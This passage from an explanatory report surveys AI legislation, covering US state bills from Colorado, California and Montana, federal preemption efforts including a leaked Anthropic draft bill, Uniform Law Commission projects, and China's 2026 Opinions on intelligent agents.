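| Duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems | Colorado's 2024 act and the related Connecticut bill | Connecticut's Senate passed its bill in 2024 but the House did not; Virginia's governor vetoed a version in 2025; Texas began with a similar bill and enacted a much narrower one |
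| Published safety plans and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models | California's 2025 act | New York's governor signed a similar act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's |
| A "right to compute", which limits state restrictions on owning and using computers | Montana's 2025 act | The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of conservative legislators and businesses, offers a model act |

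Colorado's law imposed duties on employers, lenders, landlords and insurers as well as AI companies, which gave many industries a reason to lobby against similar bills in other states. California's law applied mainly to a handful of large AI developers, which probably made it easier for other states to copy, although one close imitation is little evidence of that.

The industry also objects to the number of different state laws. When Florida senator Tom Leek proposed an AI bill, Tom Mann of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the bill would add to companies' compliance burdens "without delivering clear safety benefits", CBS News reported. In 1999, the association had opposed UCITA, a uniform act.

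### Proposals to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal that would override conflicting state laws.

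The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Senator Mark Warner said it took some steps in the right direction but lacked "significant substance" (*Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had her own broad bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and sought support from outside the industry. AI Law Wiki (2026) lists endorsements from the child-safety group Enough Is Enough and from the AI Policy Network, which liked the bill's provisions on collecting data about AI incidents.

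Congress has passed few laws on AI. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers selected bills up to 3 August and lists only one enacted law, the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act against non-consensual sexual images. Several pending bills would each override state law on a single subject. The NO FAKES Act would displace state laws on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, but preserve claims that people could already bring under state law as of 2 January 2025.

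On 16 October 2026, Politico published a bill that the AI company Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A narrower override would address one of the objections but leave the court test and the lack of licensing unchanged.

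In 2000 Congress let states displace the main section of the federal electronic signature law by enacting the ULC's text. Warner's draft has no such clause. It overrides only inconsistent state law, so a state could add compatible rules but could not replace the federal ones. The NO FAKES Act would protect state claims that predate a certain point, but a state could not regain control by passing an approved text later. Steptoe's summaries of the other bills mention no clause like the one from 2000. The 2025 broadband proposal also offered states an incentive, but for not enforcing their laws.

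### The ULC and China's central route

There is also no uniform act on AI agents for Congress to name. The Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* list had 20 projects in April 2026. One is on state governments' use of AI, and none is on AI agents. Two others overlap with AI, one on brain data and related technologies and one on people's names, images and likenesses. A joint project with the ALI on payment fraud could matter to someone whose AI agent is tricked into paying by a fraudster, but it concerns the UCC's existing payment rules.

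The ULC would need several years to change this. Even if it began a study of AI agents in early 2027, under its usual procedure it could approve an act in July 2029 at the earliest, and the legislatures would then have to enact it.

China's central authorities do not have to wait for provinces to adopt a common text. In 2026 they issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. In Chinese practice, such opinions are policy directions that lower levels of government carry out, not statutes. They can set national policy quickly, but they do not by themselves give someone like Ines a rule on who pays for a mistaken order.

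The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compared the Opinions with other governments' and organisations' texts on agents and AI, including the EU's AI Act and Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents. He found that shared words such as "oversight" and "accountability" serve different ends in these texts, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). The end is economic modernisation under the direction of the Communist Party and the state in China, the protection of fundamental rights in the EU, and the integrity of markets in Singapore. Two governments could therefore adopt nearly the same wording on AI agents and still apply it very differently.
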